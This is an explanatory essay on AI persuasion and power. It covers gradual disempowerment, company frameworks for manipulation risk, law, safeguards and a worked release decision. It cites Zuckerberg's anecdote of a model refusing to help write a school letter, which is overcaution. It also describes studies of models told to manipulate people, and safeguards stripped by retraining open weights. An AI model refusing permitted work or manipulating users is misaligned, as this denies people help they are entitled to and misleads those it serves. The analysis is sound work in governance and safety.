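People could also lose influence without anyone taking it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work in them. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Workers earn money, spend it on what they want, and can strike or refuse to cooperate. If AI did nearly all the work, companies and governments would have fewer reasons to care what people wanted.

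Competition could push people to hand over their decisions. A shop owner might check every price her assistant suggests, while her rival lets his assistant set prices immediately. If he wins her customers and then lets the assistant choose suppliers too, she has to do the same or close. Both have equal access to the same system, and each decision makes sense for the person making it, but after a few years neither is really running a shop. Voters could likewise come to follow an assistant's advice every time, so that they still vote but no longer use their own judgment.

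Wide distribution does not prevent gradual disempowerment, and it may speed it up because everyone would have to keep up with rivals who also have the systems. Restriction could prevent some of it, but would leave fewer people making the remaining decisions. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. A serious accident or a popular movement could interrupt that progress, and people would still have votes and most of the jobs during the early stages. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and still serves its citizens, although it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies profiting from AI would use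 their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. If those companies also supplied the assistants that people consulted about the laws, they could bias that debate too.

### Distribution by a single company

Trajano and Luyt raise a similar concern about Meta's proposal. A private company that gives everyone AI may increase its own power along with its users' abilities. They recall that in 2015 Mark Zuckerberg defended subsidised Facebook access in developing countries, and argue that Facebook gained most from it. United Nations investigators later documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. Trajano and Luyt see this as a warning against expanding a platform faster than its owner can moderate it, though they do not claim that subsidised access caused the violence there.

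Meta's defenders could reply that Facebook showed posts to crowds, whereas an assistant mostly answers one person at a time, so it need not cause the same harm. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may also reasonably prefer help from a powerful company to no help. Both points are good reasons to offer access, but they don't show that one company should control it. Trajano and Luyt mention one alternative, SEA-LION, a model that Singapore developed around Southeast Asian languages and cultures.

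The table assumes a single supplier of hosted access. With several independent suppliers, each would have less power to favor one side in a contest, but a fraudster would have more suppliers to try.

| | A few institutions | Hosted access for nearly everyone | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can persuade whom? | The institutions can persuade the public, which has only weaker systems to answer with | Users can persuade one another within the supplier's rules, and the supplier can influence them all | Anyone can persuade anyone, including with fraud |
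| Who can alter what a system argues for? | The developer and the heads of the institutions | Mainly the supplier | Anyone who runs or passes on a copy |
| Who has more computing power behind the same model? | The institutions | The supplier, then the customers who pay most | Owners of data centres and people who can afford to rent them |
| What can anyone withdraw after harm? | Access, unless the institution runs its own copy | Accounts and whole versions of the model | Almost nothing |
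| Who can detect misuse? | Insiders and any inspectors they admit | The supplier can detect misuse by users, and outside testers may detect misuse by the supplier | Anyone can examine a copy, but nobody can see all its uses |

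## Setting the terms of release

Before distributing a model, widely or not, a company has to decide whether it is ready. The large developers all follow roughly the same procedure. They set a threshold, the level of ability at which a model would be dangerous without extra safeguards, and test the model against it. If the model comes close, they add safeguards. They then decide who may use it and watch for misuse. Developers have worked out this procedure in detail for biological weapons and hacking, but much less for persuasion.

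### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: persuasion, hacking, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. A model would have reached the highest of four levels for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had already reached "medium", the second level, when OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025.

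OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it. There must be a plausible route to harm and a way to measure the ability that would cause it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, in that people could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to put right. OpenAI states that persuasion does not fit these criteria but does not say which of them it fails. It also argues that many of the problems persuasion raises need solutions from society as a whole. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promises to handle the rest through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

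Persuasion seems to meet at least two of the criteria. Researchers can measure it on volunteers, which they can't do with a biological attack, and no machine in 2021 could outargue experts for pennies. The case for removal is stronger on severity, because nobody has traced thousands of deaths to a chatbot's arguments and the effect of one conversation mostly fades. But voters could be persuaded to elect a government that starts a war, and the election could not be undone. The removal was still defensible for the models of 2025, but it is harder to defend for a far more persuasive system, which could do great harm too slowly or indirectly to meet the criteria.

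thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that persuasion did not even become a "research category", OpenAI's name for abilities it does not yet track but has promised to study. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The change has practical consequences. OpenAI's promise to seek outside tests of a model's abilities covers only the tracked categories, and no score for persuasion now obliges the company to hold a model back.

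Harmful manipulation has since reappeared as one of four systemic risks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with European and Californian law. Systemic risks include those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower bar than in the other framework. But OpenAI sets three levels of danger for hacking and none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

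Monitoring makes sense for influence operations, which an investigator can recognise from the behaviour of many accounts. It would be much less useful against a model that shifted people's opinions through its ordinary answers, because no customer would be misusing the model.

### Google DeepMind's threshold and tests

Google DeepMind did the opposite. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to add to severe harm. Before releasing such a model to the public, the company must make a written case that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

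Google gives no figure for "substantially" and, like OpenAI, calls its approach exploratory. In April 2026 it added lower levels for less extreme harm from weapons and from models that evade human control, but not from manipulation. A model that helped fraudsters take modest sums from many people might therefore never reach any level. For a model that does reach the manipulation level, Google asks for only moderate protection against theft, reasoning that manipulation does its harm slowly and society can defend itself. That is reasonable for political persuasion but less so for fraud, where the victim's money may be gone within an hour.

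*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model that researchers had told to manipulate them, some to a model without that explicit instruction, and others to no AI. The researchers measured how far people's beliefs and choices changed, for example in simulated investments, and how often the model used manipulative tactics. Models used these tactics most when told to. They were least effective on health topics, and success in one field did not predict success in another. A single persuasion score could therefore mislead a developer, who would need to test each use that could do serious harm.

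Google has released the materials so that others can repeat the studies. Hackenburg and colleagues explain that the UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, withholds most of the conversations from their study, partly because someone could use transcripts marked with each listener's change of opinion to train a more persuasive model.

Other developers handle persuasion risks in different ways. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but said it did not understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it. It relies more on usage rules against influence operations, and its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include tests of how evenly Claude treats opposing political views. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, and Grok 4.20 was one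 of the models in the contest with expert persuaders. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers persuasion and manipulation as one of five dangers. These developers don't measure manipulation on a common scale, so a buyer or regulator can't tell which model is the most manipulative.

OpenAI and Google may accept weaker safeguards if a rival has already released a similar model with fewer protections. OpenAI would do this only if it announced the change and stayed more cautious than the rival. This is sensible for each company, since strict safeguards achieve little if people can get the same ability elsewhere, but one careless release could lower standards across the industry. That may already have happened for persuasion, because anyone can train a small open model to persuade.

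### What the law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An honest assistant that wins an argument with good evidence does not break this rule, however persuasive it is. The Act therefore restricts how people use a system rather than who may have it.

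Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to do more before release. They must assess their most advanced models for four risks, including harmful manipulation, and decide whether each risk is acceptable. METR (2025) has drafted an example of a framework a developer could write to follow the code. Signing is voluntary, and Meta, which has the most ambitious plan for wide distribution, declined in 2025.

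Other laws require disclosure. Article 50 of the AI Act generally requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine. Since 2019, California has banned bots that hide what they are in order to sell something or influence a vote. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. As that date approached, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents. Disclosure rules usually don't restrict access, but companies may withdraw a service when they have to follow detailed rules about how it behaves, as the Chinese example shows.

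American federal policy is looser. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these measures determines who gets a system, so the companies still decide that.

### How well the safeguards work

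Labels are the most common safeguard, but they do little to make AI less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Gallegos and colleagues in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a chatbot persuaded voters no better when it posed as a human. A label can still help someone decide whether to start a conversation.

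The evidence for accuracy requirements is better. In the conspiracy experiment, an instruction to be truthful made GPT-4o much worse at promoting false theories but not at debunking them. In the contest with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some AI models were more accurate than the humans and others were far less accurate, which suggests that developers have room to improve accuracy. Developers will have to make these improvements themselves, because listeners rarely notice false claims. But an accurate system can still mislead people by leaving out inconvenient facts.

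Developers can also train models to refuse. In August 2025, the research organisation FAR.AI found that four leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, almost always tried to persuade people when asked to argue for controversial or conspiratorial claims, but did so less often when the topic was clearly harmful. FAR.AI's follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that newer GPT and Claude models had improved while Gemini had become worse. Covert campaigns are harder to refuse than extreme requests, because each message may look harmless by itself. If one customer generates a hundred friendly comments about a tax, only someone who can see all the accounts behind them would notice that they share a source.

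Limits on length and speed removed AI's lead over coached debaters, but the slower AI still moved people by almost 10 percentage points. Length limits are also hard to impose. When the researchers told models to keep their messages to a certain length, some regularly wrote too much and others too little, so the team had to adjust the target every day. A supplier would need software outside the model to enforce a strict limit. Such a limit would make more sense for messages to strangers than for a long explanation that a user has requested.

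Identity checks can apply to everyone who posts online or only to customers who want to contact many people. South Korea took the broader approach in 2007, requiring large websites to verify the identities of people who posted comments. Its Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012 because it restricted free speech without clear public benefit. Checking only customers who send messages in bulk would affect far fewer people and make it harder to run a thousand false identities. A determined government could probably still find people to register on its behalf.

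Audits can find bias that individual users miss, though testers have to repeat them whenever the supplier changes the model. A law could also require personal agents to put their users' interests first, as lawyers must for their clients. An agent would have to disclose who pays for it and could not take money from the other side of a deal. Meta promises agents that share the user's goals and not the company's, but it could abandon that promise more easily than a legal duty. No experiment has tested such a duty for AI. Anthropic's market suggested that users would rarely know when to complain, so auditors would have to enforce the duty.

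Most of these safeguards depend on the developer's control of the model. Google DeepMind warns that publishing a model's weights may let people remove any safeguard trained into it or deployed with it.

| Safeguard | What remains after the weights are published |
|---|---|
| Labels | The legal duty, if authorities can find the person running the copy |
| Accuracy training and refusals | Protection against ordinary users, until someone retrains the model |
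| Limits on length and speed | Limits set by messaging services |
| Identity checks | Checks by messaging services, social networks and banks |
| Monitoring by the developer | Nothing on other people's computers |
| Audits for bias | Better access to the original copy, but no control over altered ones |
| A duty of agents to their users | A duty on companies that sell agents, but little hold on anonymous suppliers |

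Safeguards outside the model therefore hold up best when its weights are released openly. For example, a bank can delay a suspicious payment no matter which AI system persuaded the customer to make it.

### A worked decision

The company in this example and its scores are imaginary. The company wants to offer a hosted assistant to 200 million people and later publish the weights.

The company first decides how much influence it would tolerate, because it might be tempted to relax the threshold after seeing the results. It sets the limit at an average lasting shift of half a percentage point across all users on any political issue. At the rate found in the American voter experiment, a shift of that size might change one vote in 200. That could decide a close election, and some people would reasonably want a stricter limit. The company expects one user in ten to discuss any given issue with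 the assistant, so the average shift among those users has to stay below 5 points.

The company tests persuasion on harmless questions and uses false claims that it can correct afterwards. A score passes only if its whole margin of error is on the safe side of the threshold.

| Test | Threshold | Invented score and margin of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting shift after four weeks of daily conversations, with the model told to persuade | Below 5 pp | 7 pp (5.5 to 8.5) | Fail |
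| The same, without an instruction to persuade | Below 1 pp | 0.3 pp (−0.3 to 0.9) | Pass |
| Shift towards a false claim, with safeguards | Below 3 pp | 1.8 pp (0.8 to 2.8) | Pass |
| Shift towards a false claim, after testers spend $10,000 on retraining | Below 3 pp | 12 pp (10.5 to 13.5) | Fail |
| Staged covert campaigns stopped within 1,000 messages | At least 90% | 94% (92% to 96%) | Pass |

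Such tests are expensive. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, a test with a margin as narrow as the one in the second row needs about 13,000 people in each group, although adjusting for their initial opinions would reduce that number.

The company keeps the weights private, because a little retraining removed the safeguards against false claims. It still offers hosted access, because the assistant failed the first test only when told to keep persuading the same person, and the company can forbid that on its own computers. Users can ask for a speech, a complaint or the best case for a policy. Customers who want the assistant to message strangers must prove who they are, tell recipients who is contacting them, and keep the messages short. The company leaves other conversations private, as Meta wants, but it can review those of accounts that contact strangers to look for covert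 campaigns.

For the first three months, the company gives the assistant to 2 million randomly chosen applicants and leaves another 2 million with its previous model. It then surveys 40,000 people from each group, which gives it an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. If the new assistant has moved opinions by more than half a point towards one side of an issue, the company withdraws it and looks for the cause. It keeps a smaller comparison group for a year, because an effect that builds slowly might not appear in the first survey.

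The decision about the weights could also change if outside tests showed that open models, after the same cheap retraining, could already move people by 12 points towards a false claim. Keeping these weights private would then do little to prevent persuasion, but the company would still have to consider other dangers, such as help with hacking.

Who decides on a release also matters. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. This offers some protection against executives who want to launch on time, but the directors are still responsible for a company that profits from the launch.

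### Objections from free speech and access

Persuasion is a normal part of democracy, and a rule against being too persuasive could punish people for having good arguments. Suppliers can also mistake disagreement for harm. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg complains that a leading model refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. This is one anecdote from a competitor, but if millions of people relied on the same model, a refusal like this would put the same opinion at a disadvantage for all of them.

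The terms in the example avoid much of this problem because they restrict hidden identities and repeated pressure, whatever opinion is being promoted. An accuracy rule is harder to defend, since someone has to decide what is true. A supplier can reduce the danger by applying the rule only to claims that people can check, showing its evidence, and letting users decide questions such as whether testing is good for children.

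The objection is stronger against OpenAI's limits on campaigning and lobbying. A rich campaign can hire staff or run an open model, while a volunteer with a good case may have only a chatbot. It would be fairer to let both campaign openly and forbid both from pretending to be someone else.

Zuckerberg also argues that restricting what individuals can do with AI concentrates power, and that delaying American releases by even a month could help foreign competitors. Delay does have a downside, since a tenant whose eviction hearing is next week gains nothing from an assistant that arrives in three months. Keeping the previous model available reduces this problem, and the company can continue its research during a short trial of the new one. The argument about concentration of power applies better to restrictions with no end date or outside review.

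A developer should also compare an AI's arguments with the ones people would otherwise hear. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so an AI that is only fairly accurate could still leave voters better informed.

Sometimes people want to be persuaded. Simon gives the example of helping someone quit smoking, which might take an encouraging conversation every evening for a month. The imaginary company's ban on repeated persuasion would forbid this. The company should make an exception when the person being persuaded chose the goal and can stop at any time, but not when an employer, a campaign or the company itself chose the goal for them.
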